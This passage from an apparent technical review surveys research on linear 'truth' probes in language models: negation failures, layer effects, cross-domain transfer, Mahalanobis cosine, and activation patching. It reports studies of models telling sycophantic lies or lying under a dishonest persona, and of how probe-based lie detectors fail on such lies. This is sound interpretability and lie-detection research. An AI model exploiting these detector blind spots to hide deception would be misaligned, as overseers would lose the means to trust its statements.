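Marks and Tegmark looked for an explanation by plotting the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, both sets separated along the same direction. They suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. The pattern fits this suggestion, but it comes from three models of one family.

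Mass-mean probes transferred worse than logistic regression and CCS in the 7B model and matched them only in the two larger models. The later version of the paper accordingly dropped the 2023 abstract's claim that mass-mean probes transfer better. Even the 2023 results showed only a slight average advantage, in the original LLaMA-13B. Marks and Tegmark also could not explain why, in the 70B model, mass-mean probes did poorly when trained on statements about cities and their negations but well when trained on both kinds of number comparison.

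The LessWrong report gives the method somewhat more support. It compared eight ways of training a probe on 18 datasets and ten layers. A plain difference in means transferred best, recovering on average 92.8% of the accuracy available from training on the test dataset itself. Marks added that whitening the direction had improved results on data like the training data and worsened them elsewhere. This supports his and Tegmark's choice to use the whitened probe only within a dataset.

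### The failure on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already shown that a probe could do badly on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, trained ten copies for each test and kept the most accurate. Then they negated statements from two of the datasets, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

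| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, other negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies, no negations in training | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, other negations in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

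When the training data contained no negations, accuracy on negated statements was below 50% in five of the six results. A badly placed threshold can lower accuracy to 50% but usually not further, so the classifier must have tended to give false negated statements higher scores than true ones.

The classifier in the third row of the table was trained on every fact in its affirmative form and on 550 negated statements about companies. It still labelled at most 60% of the negated facts correctly.

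Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in its training data but not much beyond it. They listed many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" and "true and commonly believed". Researchers can rule out the first by testing the classifier on negated statements. Ruling out all of them is harder, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, which tend to be verifiable and widely accepted.

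Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. It met its training objective almost perfectly but reached only 50–57% accuracy. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. Such a probe satisfies both terms of the CCS loss because its outputs for each pair add up to about one and neither is close to one half.

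Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation. That was not enough here, perhaps because the probe had a hidden layer and could use differences between the groups other than their averages.

### How one extra feature can turn the axis

Marks and Tegmark proposed a feature that would explain why probes reverse on negated statements. Suppose that a model represents how closely two names are associated, as "Beijing" is with "China". This "close association" ignores the word "not":

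| Statement | True? | Closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | No | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | No |

Association and truth match in the first two rows, so a probe trained on affirmative statements can use either. They differ in the last two, where a probe that uses association gets every negated statement wrong.

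A short calculation shows what happens when a model represents both features. Let $t$ and $f$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for truth and association. Among affirmative statements, the average true activation differs from the average false one by $g$ along $t$ and by $q$ along $f$. The mass-mean directions for affirmative and negated statements are then

$$\theta_A = g\,t + q\,f, \qquad \theta_N = g\,t - q\,f,$$

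and the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_N) = \frac{g^2-q^2}{g^2+q^2}.$$

When association is much stronger than truth, the cosine between the two directions is close to −1, so they point in nearly opposite directions. When the two features are equally strong, the directions are perpendicular. As truth becomes stronger than association, they move towards pointing the same way.

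Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in their plots. In the original LLaMA-13B, the activations for cities and negated cities did not separate true statements from false ones at layer 6. At layer 8, true and false statements separated in both datasets, but in opposite directions, and by layer 10 the two directions were perpendicular. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions were opposed in early layers, perpendicular at layer 12 and eventually aligned. One interpretation is that the model first computes association and later computes something closer to truth.

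When the combined data has equal numbers of each kind of statement, its mass-mean direction is the average of $\theta_A$ and $\theta_N$, which is $g\,t$. Association cancels, as the reversed feature did in the earlier worked example.

Text probability would cancel too, at least roughly, because it also depends on the names and changes little when "not" is added. Association and probability are therefore hard to tell apart in these datasets. A reversal on negated statements shows that a probe is tracking something other than truth, but that could be association, probability or a mixture of the two.

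In 2023, Marks and Tegmark considered two other explanations for the misaligned axes. The model might have no truth feature, only features such as number size and word association that sometimes correlate with truth. They thought this was hard to reconcile with successful transfer between very different datasets. Alternatively, the model might represent the truth of affirmative statements, negated statements and comparisons as separate features, which was harder to exclude.

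### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into a model that they could fit to data. They approximated the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. True statements score higher than false ones along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ when the statements are affirmative, and lower when they are negated. Bürger and colleagues chose $t_G$ and $t_P$ to minimise the total squared error.

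With balanced data, the solution is simple. Half of a dataset's statements are true, so the difference between its true and false averages is $2(t_G + t_P)$ if it is affirmative and $2(t_G - t_P)$ if it is negated. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, averaging over the datasets of each polarity gives

$$t_G = \tfrac14(\theta_A + \theta_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac14(\theta_A - \theta_N).$$

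The general direction is therefore parallel to the mass-mean direction of the combined data. Bürger and colleagues add an account of the part that cancels.

The coefficient of $t_P$ is the product of truth and polarity. In the city statements, this product is 1 exactly when the city is in the country named, with or without "not", as one would expect from close association. A direction that simply detected "not" would differ from $t_P$ because it would give every affirmative statement about the same score, so it could not separate the true ones from the false ones.

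Bürger and colleagues used affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols, animal classes and inventors. They read activations at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. When they fitted the directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth, $t_G$ classified both affirmative and negated statements well. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was close to zero.

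They also checked whether two dimensions were enough. For each topic, they averaged the activations of true and false statements separately, which removes most variation unrelated to truth, and then computed the principal components of these averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained more than 60%. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with $t_G$, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with $t_P$. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B-Instruct, LLaMA2-13B-chat and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

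One truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would describe the same plane equally well. Bürger and colleagues preferred $t_G$ and $t_P$ because true and false number comparisons separated along $t_G$ only. This fits the association account, since the two numbers in "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" are not associated in the way that Paris and France are.

The full classifier, TTPD, combines $t_G$ with a separate direction that detects polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It reached 93.9% accuracy on topics outside the training data, compared with 94.5% for logistic regression and 82.3% for CCS. Logistic regression was trained on the same balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements and performed about as well, so the training data seem to matter more for new topics than TTPD's method does.

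TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression on the number comparisons, which neither classifier had seen in training. It labelled 98% of "larger than" and 97% of "smaller than" statements correctly, while logistic regression averaged 90% and 87% and varied widely between training runs.

Balancing affirmative and negated statements does not remove every misleading feature. When Bürger and colleagues removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a new probe could still separate true city statements from false ones, but a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred. They inferred that some features correlate with truth within a single topic, so they used equal numbers of statements from each topic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which Bürger co-wrote, later found that many probes fail when a model plays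 someone with false beliefs. It called for training data that separate truth from such confounding concepts more generally.

### The reversal depends on the layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer in each model, while Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each probe on the negated statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true and false affirmative statements almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked well on negated statements too.

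An AUROC near 0 requires a very reliable signal. The early probes almost always ranked the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France" above the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Japan", so they were probably detecting whether the city and country match. Testing them only on affirmative statements would have hidden the problem.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance lay along each of the two directions:

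| Layer | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | the larger share | the smaller share, and falling |

These shares fit the earlier calculation. If the two directions are perpendicular, the shares are roughly proportional to $g^2$ and $q^2$. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions would then be about −0.6 at layer 7, zero at layer 12 and positive at layer 16.

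Bürger and colleagues also chose layer 12 for the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transition in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The two findings are compatible, since several models may pass through a stage at which both directions are strong, and a researcher who picks the layer with the greatest separation may often choose one from that stage. For someone building a probe, the result suggests trying a later layer as well as adding negations to the training data.

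A smaller model shows the reversal about halfway through its layers. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in four forms (true or false, affirmative or negated) and tested directions on held-out facts. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements.

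The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If they are about equally long, the polarity-sensitive part is roughly one and a half times as long as the general part. The general direction can evidently work well even where it is the shorter one. But a method without labels could easily miss it. When Vicidomini extracted the main direction of difference from a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, that direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and only 0.157 with $t_G$.

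Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe, including mass-mean and logistic regression, on affirmative statements about one topic and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
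| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of probe made almost no difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues disagreed with Levinstein and Herrmann, concluding that the failure lies in the language model rather than the probe. A weak model may not represent truth consistently across negation.

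The trend with capability agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results on scale, but the comparison is limited. An AUROC of 0.51 counts as a success, although such a probe would be useless in practice. Bao and colleagues also read only one layer of each model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this was layer 13, next to the point where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a probe on a deeper layer might have succeeded on more topics.

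Depth cannot explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the middle, and still found accuracies below chance. They used an older model and a non-linear classifier, and they took activations over the last word instead of the full stop. Training a linear probe at the full stop in every layer of LLaMA-30B would help show which of these differences mattered.

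## Transfer to other kinds of truth, harder tasks and new wording

The experiments so far used only short statements about facts and numbers. A lie detector would also have to work on fiction, exam answers and sums, and researchers disagree about whether any truth direction works on all of these. They disagree partly about how to interpret a failure. If a direction learned from geography fails on ethics, the model may have no direction that separates true from false in both, or it may have one that the geography statements did not pick out.

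### How training can miss a shared direction

Suppose a model has a weak truth feature shared by all domains, and each domain also has a strong feature that correlates with truth only in that domain. In each domain, the mean activations for true and false statements differ by 3 along the shared feature and by 20 along the domain's own feature. The features are perpendicular, and within each class, activations have a standard deviation of 1 along each feature.

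For normally distributed scores, the AUROC depends only on $s$, the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shared direction has $s = 3$ and an AUROC of 0.98 in every domain. The mass-mean direction from a single domain combines 3 parts of the shared feature with 20 parts of the specific one. In a second domain its score gap is only $3 \times 3 = 9$, while the specific part adds noise and raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{3^2 + 20^2} \approx 20.2$. That gives $s \approx 0.45$ and an AUROC of 0.62. The cosine between the two domains' mass-mean directions is 0.02, even though a direction that works in both exists. Whitening would not help, because the spread is the same along every feature.

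Pooling statements from more domains dilutes the specific features:

| Domains in the training data | AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.93 |

Without a shared feature, every figure in the table would be 0.50. But on the training domains, the pooled direction has an AUROC of at least 0.98 in both cases, because it includes part of each domain's own feature. A direction that works on all the domains it was trained on may therefore be a sum of unrelated directions, so a test on a domain left out of training is more informative.

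### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work everywhere to some that work in one domain. To test this, they assembled statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | True | False |
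|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

The ethical items came from an existing dataset. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the others, about 1,200 of each kind, and produced the false versions by inserting "not", changing a quantity or swapping a name.

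They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after a user with an impressive biography had stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and biography, in which the user prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone cannot distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

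The expectation-inverted lying setup puts Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie.

The probe was a logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, trained on activations averaged over the whole response. Ying and colleagues also tried mass-mean probes and Fisher's discriminant, and chose this combination because it transferred best between the five kinds of truth. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to mass-mean probes.

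A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Probes trained on the lies also failed on the five kinds of truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28, well below chance.

On the expectation-inverted set, a probe that tracked the facts regardless of the instruction would give the "lies" higher scores, so its AUROC would be near 0. A probe that tracked what the user expects would have an AUROC near 1. An AUROC of 0.55 fits neither case, so the pretence seems to disrupt the factual signal that the probe reads rather than leave it intact or flip it.

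The sycophancy result is harder to interpret because the model may not be lying when it switches its answer. The invented users included a Stanford physics professor and a DeepMind scientist, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident, as it might if it were deferring to an expert. It switched in only 8.5% of cases overall. But mislabelled answers probably don't fully explain the result, because Ying and colleagues got similar transfer results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that each switch replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

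When they trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that domain-general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. A single direction does work for all these datasets, but the training data included every test domain, so that direction could be a sum of domain-specific ones, as they acknowledge. They also warn that a new type of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

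Sycophancy seems to grow more distant from the other domains when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The probe directions were also less closely aligned in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, this loss of alignment appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they have so far shown only a correlation.

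### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes would transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer, because activations hardly vary along most directions. Each activation has 8,192 coordinates, but the effective number of dimensions in these data was below 100. A probe's weights along the remaining directions barely affect its scores, but they count fully in the cosine.

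Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by $\Sigma_x$, the covariance of the whole test dataset:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma_x w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma_x w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma_x w_B}}.$$

They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

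Two probes with weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they seem almost opposed. If the data has a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.001 along the second, their weighted cosine is 0.95, because nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, where both weights are 1.

In the truth experiments, $w_A$ is the probe under test and $w_B$ is a reference probe trained on the test domain. A linear fit on the weighted cosine between them explained 98% of the variation in the AUROC of $w_A$, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

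Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out why. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, the scores within each are normally distributed, and the reference probe is Fisher's discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. Multiplying this vector by $\Sigma_x$ gives a multiple of $\theta$, as in Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern. The numerator is then proportional to $w_A \cdot \theta$, which is the gap between the average scores that $w_A$ gives to true and false statements. After we divide by the standard deviations, the result depends only on $s$ and on how separable the test domain is. If the domain is highly separable, it approaches

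$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}.$$

The AUROC is also a function of $s$, and the two functions flatten out in a similar way:

| $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These values lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The relation held in three language models, at several layers, and on datasets unrelated to truth, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every case. The ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

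With difference-in-means probes, $R^2$ dropped to 0.79. The proof requires the reference to be close to Fisher's discriminant, because multiplying $\theta$ by $\Sigma_x$ does not generally give a multiple of $\theta$. The probe under test does not have to meet this requirement, so the weighted cosine can still be used to compare a mass-mean direction with a new domain, as long as the reference is a logistic regression or a whitened probe.

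The weighted cosine closely fits the AUROC, but both measure how well $w_A$ separates the test data, so a low weighted cosine largely restates the failure rather than explaining it. Computing it also requires labelled data from the test domain, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate truth features.

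### Isolating general and specific directions by erasure

To separate general truth directions from more specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which the model lies about insider trading. The next four also worked across domains. After removing all five, and then further directions shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

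Finding five general directions does not mean that the model has five general truth features. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, removing the mass-mean direction of the pooled data would have erased truth from that data in one step. The weights of a logistic regression usually point in a different direction, so removing that direction leaves some information about truth for the next probe to find.

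In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions that only some domains share. They used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the others. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own domain, while accuracy on the erased domain fell to chance. Probes still transferred between some of the remaining domains, but not all. If erasing definitional truth stops a probe trained on fictional statements from working on empirical ones, then whatever the fictional and empirical domains shared must have overlapped with definitional truth. The fictional domain must also have had a truth signal outside that overlap, since the retrained probe still worked on fictional statements.

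The pattern of losses differed between domains. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which any subset of domains can share directions, and it assigned most of the capacity to subsets of three to six domains. The model assumes that contributions to AUROC add up, which may not hold because AUROC cannot exceed 1.

These results are good evidence that probes can use information that generalizes to different degrees, but weaker evidence that all of this information concerns truth. A direction that works in only one domain may reflect how Gemini words its false statements about fiction. Held-out accuracy cannot rule this out, because the held-out statements come from the same source.

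### Transfer between question-answering tasks

In the studies above, the model mostly read statements that someone else had written. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe can detect when the model's own answer is correct. They trained logistic regressions on seven question-answering datasets, using the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes transferred among three collections of factual questions, but transferred poorly to and from biology and mathematics.

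Most of the cosines between Azizian and colleagues' probes were below 0.5. Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different they are, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, and random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space typically have cosines of about 0.02. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty sets most weights to zero, and found that probes for different tasks used largely different coordinates. But when several coordinates carry the same information, such a penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two sparse probes can detect the same signal using different coordinates.

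Their tests on held-out tasks are more convincing. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. The researchers then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the six single-task directions, but this also fell short. A more flexible classifier with 16 small neural networks was no better. A probe trained on all seven tasks came close to the task-specific probes, but so did the sum of the seven separate weight vectors, as one would expect if the joint probe were a sum of task-specific directions.

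The probes may also have failed to transfer because they learned to recognise easy questions. A probe can score well this way when each question comes with the model's own answer, but what makes a question easy differs between biology and arithmetic. This could limit transfer even if the model had a general direction for the truth of statements.

Six training tasks may also be too few. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used 41 datasets for training and eight from other tasks for testing, including summaries and story endings. They tested both logistic regression and mass-mean probes, which makes theirs one of the most useful studies here. These are the average accuracies on the eight test datasets for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where guessing gives 50%:

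| Training data | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus related datasets | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| The same, plus examples from the test datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Asking the model directly gave 64.8% in the setting of the second row. In Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe beat logistic regression by a larger margin, 77.1% to 72.2%. Variety in the data mattered much more than the amount, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

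The last row shows a drawback of the mass-mean method. Adding examples from the test datasets raised logistic regression's score by almost eight points but mass-mean's by only two. The mass-mean method averages over more than 40 datasets, so each has little effect, whereas logistic regression can adjust its weights to fit them all. Averaging probably also helps mass-mean probes on unfamiliar tasks, because it prevents any one dataset's quirks from dominating.

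Liu and colleagues interpret their results as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane. The probes' 70% accuracy on new tasks suggests that the tasks share some feature, but that feature could partly be the writing style of GPT models, which wrote many of the false answers in both the training and test data. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, whereas Marks and Tegmark probed the residual stream. When Liu and colleagues probed the residual stream, accuracy was at least three percentage points lower.

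In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) applied a method very close to mass-mean probing to residual-stream activations. They took 50 questions each from school science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA, scaled every activation to length 1, and computed the mean difference between correct and wrong answers for each dataset. In each of five models, the cosine between any two of the resulting directions was no higher than about 0.31.

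Yet in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where all the cosines were below 0.16, choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing them with the model's own probabilities. The biology direction gave no improvement, perhaps because it came from a small and noisy set of examples. So mass-mean directions, too, can transfer well despite a low ordinary cosine. But the science direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points in three small models, compared with about 40 for TruthfulQA's own direction, and it reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

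Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe, including mass-mean, on simple statements like those of Marks and Tegmark. They then applied the probes to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on exam questions, trivia, questions about a given passage and news summaries. All four kinds transferred to some degree, and on the exam questions they generally did better than probes trained on exam questions. Worked examples in the prompt usually helped the probes, even when three of the five examples gave wrong answers. This suggests that the probes responded to the final answer rather than to the truth of the text as a whole.

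They also used a probe, a linear support vector machine, to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct, compared with 64.1% of the 80% that the probe accepted. This means the filter kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. That is an improvement, but it is far from the near-perfect scores that probes reach on simple statements.

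### Counting, arithmetic and requests to judge

Transfer can also fail because the model has not yet computed whether the statement is true. Poulis and colleagues tested this by making tasks harder while keeping the subject the same. Their counting statements have the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. Judging these statements requires the same facts as judging "The city of Munich is in Germany", but the model must also count the matching cities.

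A logistic regression separated true from false statements almost perfectly when the list had two cities. Its performance dropped with three cities, and only slightly further with four or five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. The model's activations on five-city lists therefore contained some information about truth, but the probe trained on two-city lists mostly missed it.

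Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to a very different subject, averaging 0.96 on simple, negated and conjoined statements about cities. But it did much worse on sums with two or three operations, and a probe trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Even probes trained on the hardest sums did poorly on them.

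If a logistic regression trained on a task cannot separate its true and false statements, a mass-mean direction is unlikely to do so, because it is one of the directions the regression could have learned. This part of the evidence therefore applies fairly directly to mass-mean probing. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the models could judge the harder statements at all. The harder statements were also longer, and the models had no more than nine billion parameters.

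The prompt also matters. In most of these experiments, the model reads only a statement, but Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the probe directions found with this prompt were almost perpendicular to the original ones, and at some layers the original probes performed much worse on the new activations. But transfer from arithmetic to facts improved. It rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and from weak to 0.96 for those trained on two operations.

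Replacing the question with meaningless words or a request to read the sentence moved the directions less and did not bring this improvement. The question without "Answer:" also left the directions close to the originals. One explanation is that the activation after "Answer:" reflects the verdict the model is about to output. That would make the direction more uniform across tasks, but also closer to a direction for saying "yes". The effect varied between models, and in the two Gemma models the instructions mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

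All these probes were logistic regressions. A mass-mean direction comes from the same activations, so it would probably shift with the prompt too, but the size of the shift is unknown. The safest course is to compute the direction with the prompt that will be used in practice.

### Typos, word order and translation

A robust truth direction should still work when a statement is misspelled. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, Yoda's inverted word order, and translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They trained and tested probes on the altered statements in ten models.

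On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, logistic regression and a small neural network both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both probes, and a method that asks the model whether the statement is true without using a probe, performed worse as the text became more unusual. Performance fell about as steeply on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. Translation reduced performance more than the perplexity of the translated text would predict.

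Unlike in a transfer test, each probe here trained on text with the same alterations as the text it was tested on. A probe trained on clean text might fail on typos because it learned the wrong direction, but failure after training on altered text suggests that true and false activations have moved closer together or become harder to separate. By contrast, the neural network did as well on negated statements as on the originals once it could train on them, so Haller and colleagues attribute its earlier failures on negation to the classifier and not to the model's activations.

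Haller and colleagues did not test a mass-mean probe, but it faces the same loss of separation as logistic regression, and a direction taken from clean text may do even worse. Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. With the neural-network probe, the decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, and least steep in Gemma-3 4B. Some of the alterations are artificial, and heavy typos may make a name unreadable, so the results are better evidence about unusual text than about ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues left out paraphrases because they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

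## How the intervention works: patching, shifting and scoring

A probe can transfer well to new statements even if whether the model labels them true or false depends on something else. To test for this, Marks and Tegmark changed activations inside the LLaMA-2 models and measured the effect on their next-word predictions. They located the activations that affect the true-or-false prediction, shifted them along a candidate direction, and then scored how much the prediction changed.

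### Finding the activations to change

A base model only continues text, so Marks and Tegmark wrote a prompt that makes "TRUE" or "FALSE" the natural next word. It starts with two labelled statements about other cities and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct next word is "FALSE". Changing only "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes the last statement true.

With this pair of prompts they could use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another input:

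1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. Run it on the Chicago prompt, but overwrite the activation at one token and one layer with the saved activation from the same place. Let the rest of the model run as usual.
3. Record log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.
4. Repeat for every other combination of token and layer.

If a patch raises this value from the Chicago level towards the Toronto level, the patched activation carries some difference between the two prompts that affects the verdict. Patching a token before the city name has no effect, because its activations are identical in both runs. Patching the city name before the first layer has the full effect, because this is the same as running the Toronto prompt.

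Marks and Tegmark found three groups of activations with a large effect:

| Group | Token | Depth | What it probably carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The city name | Early layers | Which city the statement is about |
| (b) | The last word of the statement and the full stop | Early to middle layers | Information about the whole statement |
| (c) | The end of the prompt | Later layers | The word the model is about to output |

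The groups suggest that attention heads copy information from the city name to the end of the statement, and from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Patching the city name in a late layer has little effect because the heads have already copied the relevant information to later tokens.

Marks and Tegmark used group (b) for the rest of their study. Activations over the city name come too early to depend on the country that follows. Group (c) comes too late. When the researchers applied the model's output layer directly to those activations, the top candidates were words such as "true" and "TRUE", so a shift there would come close to editing the answer itself. The activations in group (b) come after the whole claim but before the words "This statement is:", and they affect the verdict, so they are a plausible place for the model to store whether the statement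 is true.

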